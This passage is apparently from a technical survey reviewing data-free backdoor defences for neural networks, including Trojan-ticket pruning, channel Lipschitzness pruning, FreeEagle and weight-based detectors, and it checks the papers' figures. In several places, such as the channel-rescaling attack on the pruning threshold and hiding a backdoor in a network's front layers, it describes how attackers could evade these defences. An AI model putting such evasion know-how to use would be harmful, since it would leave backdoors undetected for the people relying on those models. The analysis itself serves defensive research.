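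The ASR comparison somewhat overstates the pruned network's advantage. Before measuring ASR, Chen and colleagues cut each recovered mask to the size of the true trigger (25 pixels on CIFAR-10), which a real defender wouldn't know. For the grey patch, the recovered trigger had a norm of 196.8 in the unpruned network and 68.0 in the pruned one, so the cut probably removed much more of the unpruned network's trigger. Neural Cleanse, run on clean images and without this cut, recovered triggers with an ASR above 97.5% from unpruned networks, so part of the gap in the table must come from how compact the patterns are. A compact pattern is still useful to a defender who wants to know what the trigger looks like, and the norm of 29.8 for the coloured patch in the pruned network is close to the true 25.

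The paper also doesn't state which network classified the stamped test images. If it was the original network, the 99.6% ASR shows that the recovered patch activates the backdoor in the network people would use. If it was the 140-weight ticket, the result is much weaker evidence of that.

A high ASR also doesn't prove that the search has found the attacker's trigger. On Restricted ImageNet, the true patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, and a pattern of that size can push an image into a class that has no backdoor. In one of the pruned networks used for comparison, the search chose the wrong class, yet its pattern had an ASR of 99.6%. In the unpruned network, the search found a working trigger for the attacker's class, with an ASR of 97.7%, but chose a different class because the trigger's norm was 1,179, compared with 13.9 for the chosen class's pattern.

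For the clean-label attack, Chen and colleagues altered every training image in the target class. On CIFAR-10 that is 5,000 images, ten times the number that the basic attack poisons. A cautious attacker would alter fewer, and altering so many may have made the backdoor easier to isolate.

WaNet, which warps the whole image, is the hardest test in the table because no patch can reproduce a warp exactly. The search still found the right class, with a patch that had an ASR of 96.7%, but only when Chen and colleagues switched off the random noise used in WaNet's training. With the noise on, the search failed in both the pruned and unpruned networks. Nguyen and Tran had added the noise to prevent automatic defences like Quarantine from detecting the attack.

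### Other ways of pruning

Chen and colleagues tested whether a winning Trojan ticket appeared under several alternatives to the standard schedule. Deleting weights at random never produced one. Deleting 10% per round worked as well as deleting 20%, but deleting 40% failed. Chen and colleagues suggest that cuts this large are too aggressive to preserve the backdoor.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this. One-shot magnitude pruning, which cuts straight to the final sparsity, did produce winning tickets, as did SNIP, which ranks weights by how much the loss depends on them. A single cut of more than 99.9% is far more aggressive than a series of 40% cuts. Perhaps the 40% steps skip over a narrow peak, although fifteen of them leave 0.047% of the weights, almost exactly the fraction at which the 20% steps produced the winning ticket for the coloured patch.

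If one-shot pruning is enough, a defender could skip most of the retraining. But the comparison covers only clean accuracy and ASR at each sparsity. It doesn't include a trigger search in the one-shot networks, so whether one-shot pruning would work for detecting backdoors is an open question.

### Is it the backdoor that remains?

The winning Trojan ticket's ASR of 94.49% and clean accuracy of 11.38% could also mean that the network has stopped distinguishing images and assigns nearly all of them to the attacker's class, with or without the trigger. A network that assigned every image to that class would have similar figures: an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%, since a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images belong to it. The share of clean images that the ticket assigns to the attacker's class would show whether this happened, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

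Wu and Wang's perturbed networks tended to put clean images in the attacker's class. Deleting a fifth of the surviving weights is also a rough perturbation, so it may have the same effect.

The shape of the curve also supports this interpretation. On their project page, Chen and colleagues describe both clean accuracy and ASR falling to a low level as pruning continues. Then, at one sparsity, the ASR surges while clean accuracy stays low. If the backdoor were the last thing pruning destroys, the ASR should stay high and then drop. A fall followed by a surge looks more like the network starting to give the same answer for every input. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the network retrains on the poisoned data in every round and could relearn the trigger after losing it.

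The trigger search provides the best evidence that the pruned network hasn't collapsed completely. If the network already assigned almost every image to the attacker's class, the search should need hardly any patch to move the rest there. For the coloured patch, it needed a norm of 29.8 on noise images and 40.4 on 100 clean images, both somewhat larger than the real trigger. The network therefore can't have already been assigning most of those images to the attacker's class. The recovered patterns were also more compact than those from the unpruned network, which suggests that the pruned network does respond to something like the real patch.

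Wang and colleagues had found earlier that a backdoor can work in a small part of a network. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how differently they responded to triggered and clean images, kept the top 1%, and set the rest to zero. The attack still worked. But they left every earlier layer intact, so this is a much weaker kind of sparsity than 140 weights in the whole network.

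The winning Trojan ticket probably contains some of the backdoor, but is also biased towards the attacker's class on images without the trigger. This bias wouldn't hurt the defender, because it would make the attacker's class easier to find, but it would mean that the 94.49% figure overstates how much of the backdoor is left.

### Clean networks

A detector also has to stay quiet when there is nothing to find. Chen and colleagues trained a network on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, pruned it in the same way, and ran the trigger search on both versions. These are the norms of the recovered triggers:

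| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 254 | 107 | 123 | 126 | 233 | 169 | 187 | 260 | 265 | 207 |
| Pruned | 436 | 292 | 476 | 379 | 300 | 303 | 301 | 240 | 392 | 259 |

They say that the norms in the pruned network are similar enough not to set off the detector. Applying the outlier rule confirms this. For the pruned network, the median norm is 302, the median distance from it is 52.5 and the lowest norm is 240, so the lowest class has an index of 62 / (1.4826 × 52.5), or about 0.80. For the unpruned network, the median is 197, the median distance is 60 and the lowest norm is 107, so the index is 90 / (1.4826 × 60), or about 1.01. Both indices are well below the threshold of 2.

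By the same figures, a class would count as infected if its norm fell below about 146 in the pruned network, or below about 19 in the unpruned one. For the grey, coloured and clean-label triggers on the same type of network, the attacker's class had norms between 14 and 68 after pruning and between 48.6 and 196.8 before, so all three would be flagged after pruning and none before. This is only a rough guide to how pruning affects detection, because it uses the spread of a clean network to judge backdoored ones. Chen and colleagues report no anomaly index for the backdoored networks. Their tables count a success when the attacker's class has the smallest norm, which helps only if one already knows that there is a backdoor.

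Testing one clean network without a false alarm gives almost no information about how often false alarms occur. A supplier that screens thousands of networks would need to know that rate, and estimating it would require testing at least dozens of clean networks.

The evidence for the Trojan score is weaker. Chen and colleagues present it as a detector in its own right, since it should be zero without an attack. But they report no scores for clean networks and set no threshold for suspicion. Every pruning run has a highest-scoring round, whatever the training data, so a peak alone doesn't indicate an attack. The closest they come to a test is a remark in the appendix about ten runs on unpoisoned data with different random seeds. In two of them, the score wrongly indicated a peak in attack success rate.

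If those two count as false alarms, the rate is 20%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. The norms above suggest that the trigger search might well reject such false peaks afterwards. In that case, the score is better seen as a way to choose which pruned network to search, while the outlier rule detects the backdoor.

### What the defender has to have

The ten-step copies and the Trojan score need the training set, just as the pruning does. The repeated retraining also takes a lot of computing. On CIFAR-10, a training run is 200 passes over the data. Reaching the 34th round takes about 6,700 passes, and the defender has to continue beyond that to see that the score has peaked. The trigger search takes much less computing. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class for their face network, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 people, and cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping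 early on unpromising classes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that pruning slows the process and name larger models as future work.

The procedure also requires the network's weights from the third pass over the training data, because each round resets the network to them. A supplier who trained the network may have saved these weights, but someone who received only the finished network and its training set will not have them. That person could train a new network from scratch and prune it instead, but this would test whether the dataset is poisoned without examining the network they received.

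Even with the saved weights, nearly everything the defender examines comes from the retraining. Quarantine is therefore a doubtful choice against an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into a network's weights and supplies a clean training set. The 33 rounds of retraining would include no triggered images, so the backdoor would probably not survive them. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attack that modifies weights, but in all of their own experiments the backdoor came from poisoned data.

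## Channel Lipschitzness pruning: removing a backdoor from the weights alone

The channel pruning method of Zheng and colleagues needs only a trained network. It computes one number for each channel from the weights and deletes the channels whose numbers are unusually high for their layer.

A trigger is a small change to an image that has a large effect on the network's output. Some channels must therefore turn a small change in the input into a large change in their own output, and a defender can look for weights that would allow this.

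"Small" here refers to the distance between two images, each treated as a list of numbers. A 3-by-3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image changes at most 27 numbers, three colour values for each of nine pixels. If the values run from 0 to 1, the patch can move the image by at most √27, or about 5.2. A faint pattern that shifts all 3,072 values by 0.1 moves it by about 5.5, so the argument covers blended patterns as well as patches.

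### How sensitive a channel can be

The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

The bars stand for Euclidean length. L is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. For g(x) = 3x + 1, L is 3.

Most of a network consists of linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix W and add a bias b. The bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted, so the layer's Lipschitz constant depends only on W. It equals the spectral norm:

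σ(W) = max over z ≠ 0 of ‖Wz‖ / ‖z‖

Between the linear layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero. This step has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it never magnifies a change. When functions run one after another, the constant of the whole chain is at most the product of their constants, so the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the linear layers' spectral norms.

Zheng and colleagues apply this to one channel at a time. Let h(x) be the output of everything before layer l, and let w_k be the weights of channel k in that layer. The channel computes w_k · h(x) + b_k, so for any two images:

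|F_k(x) − F_k(x′)| = |w_k · (h(x) − h(x′))| ≤ ‖w_k‖ × ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Replacing the last factor with the bound for the earlier layers gives an upper bound on the channel's Lipschitz constant:

U_k = ‖w_k‖ × σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) × … × σ(W⁽¹⁾)

All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so their bounds differ only in ‖w_k‖. If the product for the earlier layers is 40 and two channels have weight lengths of 0.5 and 2, their bounds are 20 and 80. The second bound would be four times the first whatever the product was, so the defender can rank the channels within a layer using only each channel's own weights.

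ResNet-18, the network in the main experiments, has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. The product above assumes a simple chain of layers, so it is not the exact bound for ResNet-18. The ranking still works because all the channels in a layer receive the same h(x), however the network computed it.

A channel can have a high bound without being sensitive. For example, its large weights might apply to earlier channels that hardly ever change. The Lipschitz constant also describes the worst possible change to an image, which may not resemble the trigger.

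### Scoring a convolutional channel

For a fully connected layer, the score is the length of a row of weights. The exact calculation for a convolutional channel is much larger. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32-by-32 image, written as an ordinary matrix, is 65,536 by 65,536.

Zheng and colleagues use a shortcut from earlier work. They arrange the channel's 576 weights as a matrix with 64 rows, one for each input channel, and nine columns, one for each position in the 3-by-3 filter. The score is the spectral norm of this matrix.

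The shortcut can change the ranking. Ignoring the edges of the image, the exact norm for a 3-by-3 filter is between one and three times the score. It is three times the score if all nine positions have equal weights, and equal to the score if only one position has any weight. A filter that averages its surroundings can therefore score lower than one that picks out a single point, even though the averaging filter can magnify a change more. The score is also no longer strictly an upper bound. Zheng and colleagues say only that the shortcut gave acceptable results.

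The weights also have to be combined with batch normalisation, a step that usually follows a convolution and keeps its outputs on a steady scale. It subtracts a stored mean from each channel's output, divides by a stored standard deviation √v_k, multiplies by a learned scale γ_k, and adds a learned shift. In a finished network all of these are fixed numbers, so the two steps together are still linear. The combined score, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is:

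score_k = |γ_k| / √v_k × σ(W_k)

Two channels with the same filter and γ can therefore have very different scores. If the filter norm and γ are both 1, a variance of 4 gives a score of 0.5, while a variance of 0.25 gives a score of 2.

The variance comes from the training data. If few training images carried the trigger, a channel that responds mainly to the trigger would have varied little in training, so the division may raise the scores of backdoor channels in particular. Zheng and colleagues don't test how much this contributes to the method's success. If this effect matters, the method relies on a statistic of the training data stored in the network, though it still needs no images.

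### The pruning rule

The whole procedure has one setting, u:

1. For each convolutional layer, compute the score of every channel.
2. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation s of those scores.
3. Mark every channel with a score above μ + u × s.
4. Set the weights of all the marked channels to zero.

Each layer has its own threshold because the scale of the bound differs between layers. In the backdoored ResNet-18 that Zheng and colleagues plotted, the axis for the bound runs to about 0.6 for the first layer and 30 for the last. A single threshold for the whole network would mostly delete channels near the output.

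Channel Lipschitzness pruning considers how much a channel's output can change when the image changes, whereas Adversarial Neuron Pruning measures sensitivity to changes in the weights. An upper bound on the change in output can be computed from the weights alone.

### Do high scores pick out backdoor channels?

To check this, the researchers used the trigger they had planted to measure each channel's trigger-activated change, the quantity that Iwahana and colleagues later had to estimate. They averaged it over the test images:

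TAC_k = average over images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x̂)‖

Here x̂ is the image with the trigger added.

Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the basic BadNets attack and plotted this change against the bound for 20 layers. They report a strong correlation but no coefficient. The trigger changed a few channels far more than the rest, and most of those channels also had unusually high bounds.

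Some correlation would appear even if the channels had nothing to do with the backdoor, because doubling all of a channel's weights doubles both its score and its response to any change in the image, including the trigger. A useful control would add a harmless patch and check whether the same channels stood out. The paper doesn't include this control, and its plots cover only one attack on one network.

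Deleting the channels is a better test, because if they merely had large weights, removing them should hurt ordinary classification at least as much as the backdoor.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs. The attackers poisoned 10% of the training data by default. The defenders set u to 3 on CIFAR-10 and to 5 on Tiny ImageNet. In the Trojan attack, the attacker designs the trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly and then retrains the network. The sample-specific attack generates a different trigger for each image. The table gives accuracy losses in percentage points.

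| Attack | CIFAR-10 ASR | Accuracy lost | Tiny ImageNet ASR | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 100% → 1.38% | 0.40 | 99.89% → 0.61% | 0.05 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89% → 1.06% | 0.91 | not tested | |
| Trojan | 100% → 2.06% | 0.52 | 99.99% → 0.77% | 0.23 |
| Clean-label | 100% → 2.84% | 1.25 | 84.74% → 0.41% | 0.23 |
| Blended | 99.62% → 1.90% | 0.10 | 99.70% → 0.74% | 0.18 |
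| Input-aware | 97.91% → 9.88% | 1.09 | 98.28% → 8.70% | 2.31 |
| WaNet | 99.67% → 0.56% | 0.44 | 99.92% → 1.57% | 1.24 |
| Sample-specific | not tested | | 99.78% → 0.42% | 3.02 |
| Average | 98.72% → 2.81% | 0.67 | 97.47% → 1.89% | 1.04 |

Average clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.43% to 62.39% on Tiny ImageNet. These are strong results for a method that uses no images. They also resolve the concern about the correlation, at least for these networks, because the deleted channels were very important to the backdoor but had little effect on ordinary classification.

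The method is also fast, taking 2.87 seconds on a CPU. Fine-tuning, the fastest of the four rival methods, took 12.35 seconds on a GPU.

The results don't carry over to every network. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method succeeded in only 2 of 16 tests on a variant of ResNet-18.

The rival methods had 500 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet. These are the average attack success rates they left:

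| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 36.07% | 55.93% |
| Fine-Pruning | 39.29% | 47.21% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 18.23% | 17.62% |
| Channel Lipschitzness pruning, no images | 2.81% | 1.89% |

Much of Adversarial Neuron Pruning's average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 comes from the all-to-all attack, where the ASR stayed at 86.22%. Its average over the other six attacks was 6.9%.

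The fourth rival, Neural Attention Distillation, trains the suspect network with guidance from a fine-tuned copy. Zheng and colleagues report an average ASR of 4.30% for it on CIFAR-10, which would make it the closest rival, but their figures for it contain mistakes. For three of the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, its accuracy and ASR match those of Adversarial Neuron Pruning to two decimal places, probably because of a copying error. On Tiny ImageNet, its average ASR is given as 62.13%, but the individual results average 45.57%. These mistakes don't affect the figures for channel Lipschitzness pruning, whose averages match the individual results.

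### How much poison the attacker used

Zheng and colleagues also ran five of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data poisoned. The table's labels for 1% and 10% appear to have been swapped, because 17 of the 20 figures labelled 1% are identical to the main results, which used 10%. They also write that the clean-label attack did best against the defence at 1% poisoning, with an ASR of about 10%, but in the table that ASR is among the results labelled 10%.

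With the labels switched back, the ASR after pruning was:

| Attack | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 2.76% | 6.42% | 1.38% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.74% | 0.76% | 1.06% |
| Trojan | 3.32% | 5.56% | 0.92% |
| Clean-label | 10.04% | 5.96% | 2.84% |
| Blended | 0.83% | 2.34% | 1.90% |

Only the clean-label attack became steadily harder to remove as the attacker used less poisoned data. Zheng and colleagues suggest that its backdoor channels have less extreme scores than those of other attacks, so a threshold based on outliers is less able to detect them.

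### The backdoor channels have to be rare

The rule deletes only outlier channels, so it can't delete a large share of any layer. Zheng and colleagues don't calculate the limit, but it follows from their threshold.

Suppose a fraction f of a layer's channels have the same high score, the rest have the same low score, and the gap between the two scores is d. Then:

- the mean is f × d above the low score
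- the standard deviation is d × √(f(1 − f))
- the high score is (1 − f) × d above the mean

The rule deletes the high-scoring channels only if

(1 − f) × d > u × d × √(f(1 − f))

Dividing both sides by d and squaring gives 1 − f > u² × f, or

f < 1 / (1 + u²)

With u = 3, the high-scoring channels must make up less than 10% of the layer. This limit doesn't depend on how extreme their scores are, because the gap d cancels out.

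In a layer of 64 channels where ordinary channels score 1 and backdoor channels score 3, the threshold is 2.94 if there are six backdoor channels, and the rule deletes all six. If there are seven, the threshold rises to 3.09 and the rule deletes none of them. The rule still deletes none if those seven channels score 30 instead of 3, because the threshold then rises to 31.3.

Real scores don't fall into two neat groups, but the limit holds anyway. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality shows that, whatever the scores are, the share of them more than u standard deviations above the mean is always below 1/(1 + u²). These are the largest numbers of channels that the rule can delete from a layer:

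| Channels in the layer | u = 3 | u = 5 | u = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 128 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | 25 | 9 | 3 |
| 512 | 51 | 19 | 6 |

The limit also implies that deleting less than 10% of each layer's channels was enough to disable seven kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, where u was 5, less than 4% was enough. The paper doesn't give the number of channels deleted, so the true shares could be much smaller. The rest of the backdoor may have been less concentrated, since disabling one necessary part is enough to stop it working.

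A backdoor doesn't need to have such a link. An attacker could spread the trigger's effect over a fifth of each layer's channels, or build it up gradually through the network. If each of 17 layers magnified the trigger's effect by only 10% more than usual, the total effect would be about five times as large as usual, with no layer standing out.

An attacker who supplies the finished network could also change the scores without changing what the network does. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output 10 times larger, and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by 10 cancels this exactly. If the attacker did this to seven harmless channels in a layer of 64, choosing factors that gave all seven the same very high score, the threshold would be above every score in the layer and the backdoor channels would escape pruning. Shortcuts limit where this works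 in a ResNet, but it still works for the channels inside each block. Zheng and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Choosing the threshold without data

The calculation of the scores is data-free in the strict sense. The choice of u is harder to defend on those terms.

Zheng and colleagues tried many values of u on CIFAR-10. As they lowered u from 10, the rule deleted more channels, and the ASR dropped to nearly zero before clean accuracy began to fall. A good value of u lies in the gap between these two drops. The gap was wide for the blended attack, where anything from 3 to 5 worked about equally well. Of the five attacks they plotted, the clean-label attack had the narrowest gap.

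The gap also varies with the type of network. Zheng and colleagues repeated the BadNets test on six networks and found that the best u for VGG-16, an older design without shortcuts, was about 9, which didn't work on the others. At u = 9 the rule can't delete anything from a layer with 64 channels, so the channels that mattered in VGG-16 must have been in wider layers. They conclude that a value between 3 and 4 generally works well across designs, but they used 5 for Tiny ImageNet and don't explain how they chose it.

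Finding the gap requires plotting both curves, which takes labelled test images and the trigger. BackdoorBench, a public library for testing backdoor attacks and defences, implements the method as *defense.clp*, which can also try a range of u values and reports accuracy and ASR using test data that include triggered images. A defender who has only the weights can count the channels each value would delete, but cannot measure how deleting them would affect accuracy or the backdoor.

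The backdoor survives if u is too high, and the network performs worse on its normal task if u is too low. A low u can even make the backdoor look stronger, as the ASR for some attacks jumped to 100% when u approached zero. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the rule deleting nearly all the channels. At u = 0 the rule deletes only the channels with above-average scores, which would typically be about half of each layer, but that could well be enough to leave a network that gives the same answer for every input.

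A small clean set would solve much of the problem of choosing u. Since the ASR usually falls first, the defender could lower u until clean accuracy started to drop. With unlabelled photographs, the defender could still check how often the pruned network agreed with the original. Both methods use clean data, though perhaps much less than Adversarial Neuron Pruning needs. With no data, the sensible choice is to set u to 3 or 4 and accept that the result is unchecked.

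### A repair without a diagnosis

The method doesn't test whether a network has a backdoor. It applies the same rule to every network, so it will usually delete some channels from a clean one too. If the scores in each layer followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of them would be more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the rule would delete around six of the roughly 4,800 channels in a ResNet-18.

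The deletion of a few channels is therefore not evidence of an attack. Comparing the scores of many clean and backdoored networks might produce a detector, but Zheng and colleagues report results only for backdoored ones. They also don't show how much accuracy a clean network would lose, which matters to anyone who wants to prune every downloaded network as a precaution.

The method also does not identify the trigger or the target class. A company could not tell from the pruned network whether a supplier had tampered with the original, and it would have no way to confirm that any backdoor had been removed.

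## Detectors that use noise inputs or the weights alone

A company choosing a supplier, or a website deciding whether to host an uploaded network, needs to know whether the network has a backdoor, as well as how to remove it. Several detectors can check for one without clean images. They instead use random noise, artificial activations for the network's middle layers, or a collection of other networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

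### Searching from random noise

In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020; not the Neural Cleanse group) alter an image of random noise to activate neurons in the second-to-last layer as strongly as possible. They expect a trigger to activate a few of these neurons unusually strongly, so this search should move any starting image towards the trigger.

The altered image x̂ is (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ, the stamping formula again, with x as the noise, m as the mask and δ as the pattern. The search solves:

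max over m, δ, w of Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x̂) − λ‖m‖₁

Here rᵢ is the output of neuron i, and wᵢ is how much that neuron counts in the sum. The numbers wᵢ can't be negative and add up to 1. The search adjusts them along with the image, so nobody has to guess in advance which neurons belong to the backdoor. For any image, the sum is largest when the most active neuron gets all the weight, so in effect the search looks for a small change to the image that drives one neuron's output as high as possible.

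The last term is the sparsity penalty, which keeps the altered area small, as in Quarantine's search. At each step, the algorithm moves every mask entry in the direction that helps the objective, then shrinks it towards zero by λ times the step size. If that amount is 0.01, a pixel outside the mask whose entry would have gained 0.004 stays outside, so only pixels with a strong effect enter the mask. The penalty makes the trigger sparse, and the method assumes nothing about how many weights carry the backdoor.

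Neural Cleanse and Quarantine repeat their search for every class. This one has no target class in it, so each noise image needs only one search. The classes come in afterwards, through the logits, which are the network's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities. With N noise images, the statistic for class k is:

L_k = (1/N) Σᵢ [ f_k(x̂ᵢ) − f_k(xᵢ) ]

L_k is the average amount by which the alteration raised the score of class k. If L_k reaches a threshold for some class, the detector reports a backdoor targeting that class.

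Wang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 starting images on ten backdoored and ten clean networks. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Starting from noise images, the AUC was 0.99 on both CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. Starting from real images, it was at most 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on Restricted ImageNet. For a clean-label attack, the AUC was 0.92 on 40 networks, 20 of them backdoored.

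Weaker backdoors were harder to detect:

| Training images poisoned | Average ASR | AUC from the data-free detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.70 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 |

Deciding whether a network has a backdoor requires a threshold, although computing an AUC does not. Wang and colleagues say that a wide range of thresholds works because the target class stands out so clearly. But L_k is measured in logits, which have no fixed scale. An attacker could halve L_k for every class, without changing any predicted label, by halving every weight and bias in the last layer. A threshold that suits one set of networks may therefore be wrong for another.

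Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) also describe their method, *DISTIL*, as data-free. It searches for the trigger with a latent diffusion model, a type of image generator. The defender needs no clean samples from the network's own task, but the generator must first be trained on a large number of images.

### FreeEagle: inventing the activations

*FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) needs no input images. It splits the network at a middle layer into a front part, which turns an image into features, and a back part, which turns those features into a class. An attacker can choose almost any trigger, but the front part must turn it into features that outweigh the ordinary ones in the back part. *FreeEagle* therefore examines only the back part.

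The method doesn't rely on sparsity. It has no trigger mask, prunes nothing and doesn't need the backdoor to sit in a few channels, which makes it a useful comparison for the methods that do. It works like this:

1. For each class c, start with random numbers in place of the front part's output. Adjust them by gradient descent until the back part confidently answers c. Do this twice and average the results.
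2. Feed each class's invented features to the back part and record the probabilities it gives to all the other classes.
3. For each class, average the probability that it received from the features of the others.
4. Measure how far the highest of these averages stands out.

In step 1, the quantity to minimise over the features h is:

CE(M(h), c) + 0.005 ‖h‖

M is the back part and CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when M gives class c a high probability. The second term keeps the features small overall without forcing most of them to zero. If the cut comes after a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, the features must also stay non-negative.

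A backdoored network has to rely less on the ordinary features of the attacked classes so that the trigger takes priority. According to Fu and colleagues, this slightly raises the target class's probability even when no trigger is present, and the difference can be as small as 0.01 versus 0.00001. Real images vary too much to reveal this difference reliably, but the invented features are more stable.

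The score in step 4 is:

A = (max v − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

The list v holds the class averages, and Q₁ and Q₃ are its lower and upper quartiles. If the quartiles are 0.001 and 0.003 and the highest average is 0.011, A is 4. A very low A is also suspicious. Cats and dogs look alike, so in a clean CIFAR-10 network the features for "dog" give "cat" a raised probability. A weak backdoor to another class adds a second high value, so neither stands out and A falls. Fu and colleagues therefore measure how far A is from a typical value for clean networks, which they set at 1 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

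They wanted to catch backdoors that defeat simpler searches. In a class-specific backdoor, the trigger works only on images from chosen source classes, so no single small change moves every image to the target class. The attacker creates this backdoor by also training the network on images from other classes that have the trigger but keep their correct labels. The triggers also include photo filters and natural features of a scene, such as a green meadow that made a network misclassify sheep. A composite trigger combines features of two classes, such as a car and a frog in one picture.

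The next table gives the true-positive rate, the share of backdoored networks that each detector caught. Each cell lists FreeEagle's rate first, then the rate Fu and colleagues measured for the noise-image detector of Wang and colleagues. All false-positive rates were between 1% and 5%.

| Data and network | Any class: patch | Any class: blended | Any class: filter | Class-specific: patch | Class-specific: blended | Class-specific: filter |
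|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 99%, 23% | 99%, 8% | 100%, 31% | 89%, 19% | 76%, 17% | 84%, 28% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-50 | 99%, 76% | 86%, 32% | 99%, 90% | 74%, 18% | 73%, 23% | 78%, 38% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 98%, 0% | 73%, 0% | 85%, 0% | 71%, 0% | 72%, 1% | 74%, 3% |
| MNIST, 7-layer network | 97%, 5% | 81%, 23% | 79%, 0% | 78%, 4% | 70%, 9% | 72%, 3% |

FreeEagle detected 62% of the networks with the meadow trigger and 86% of those with the composite trigger, with a false-positive rate of 5% in both cases. A detector adapted from Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which needs clean images, did slightly better on the composite trigger, at 90%.

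The noise-image detector did far worse here than its AUC of 0.99 would suggest. Fu and colleagues think it suits deeper networks because they allow a better reconstruction of the input. It did do best on ResNet-50, the kind of network Wang and colleagues used for the recovered images they show. The scoring was also stricter, since a detector had to catch backdoors at a fixed threshold with few false alarms. But on CIFAR-10 the noise-image detector caught almost nothing even when the trigger was a plain patch, so the original result doesn't carry over to every classifier.

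Blended triggers were mostly harder for FreeEagle to detect than patches. Fu and colleagues suggest that a patch affects only a few neurons, which must then be tied very strongly to the target class, while a blended pattern can act through many. If so, a backdoor concentrated in a few neurons is easier to detect, even for a method that doesn't look for concentration.

FreeEagle needs no images, but its threshold comes from networks already known to be clean or backdoored. For each combination of data, network and attack, Fu and colleagues set the threshold on 30% of these networks and tested on the rest. A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so couldn't set the threshold this way. When Fu and colleagues used a single threshold for all combinations, the false-positive rate was 4% and the true-positive rate fell to 65%. That was still much higher than the 11% for the noise-image detector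 and the 33% for the best rival that used clean data.

On a website that hosts 10,000 networks, 100 of them backdoored, a detector with those rates would catch 65 of the backdoored networks and wrongly flag 396 clean ones. Only about one in seven flagged networks would have a backdoor.

FreeEagle also works less well when there are few classes, because it has fewer averages to compare. The same is true when the attacker trained without the usual random alterations to the images. An attacker can hide from it by putting the whole backdoor in the front part of the network. With the traffic-sign network split at the tenth layer, this lowered FreeEagle's true-positive rate from 99% to 44%, but the attack success rate also fell to around 5%. Attacks that kept more layers for the backdoor succeeded more often but were easier to detect.

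*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), a much larger test covering more than 30,000 models, reports that existing data-free methods fail on most pre-trained models.

### Learning from other networks' weights

A defender who needs labelled networks to set a threshold can also use them to build a detector. Each round of the TrojAI programme's competition provides networks labelled clean or poisoned. Entrants use these to build a detector and submit it to a server, which runs it on networks they haven't seen. The rounds cover image classification, object detection, language models and reinforcement-learning policies.

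Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, first tested whether a backdoored network's weights are larger overall, an idea close to the one behind channel Lipschitzness pruning. On the image-classification networks of round 11, the average size of the weight tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up each layer, identified backdoored networks no better than chance. This doesn't contradict the channel-pruning results, because a few large channels would hardly change an average over the whole network. A classifier given the size of each tensor separately reached 64% accuracy, so the weights did hold some information about whether a network was backdoored.

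Their detector treats each individual weight as a possible clue. All the networks must share one architecture, so that a given position in the list of weights means the same thing in each. The basic version does the following:

1. Subtract the reference model, the public pre-trained network from which everyone in the collection started. What remains is the change made by later training.
2. Normalise each tensor by dividing it by its standard deviation.
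3. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored networks outside the training sample.
4. Score every weight in those tensors by its own AUC, and keep the 1,000 weights with AUCs furthest from 0.5.
5. Fit a linear classifier to those 1,000 numbers.

The classifier is a logistic regression. It turns the selected weights t into a probability that the network has a backdoor:

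p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a · t + b))

Training on the labelled networks sets the coefficients a and the constant b. Subtracting the reference doesn't by itself affect a linear classifier, because it shifts every network by the same amount. It helps when normalisation follows, because the division then acts on the changes alone, without the much larger weights that all the networks share. Without the subtraction, the AUC on round 10 fell from 0.96 to 0.90.

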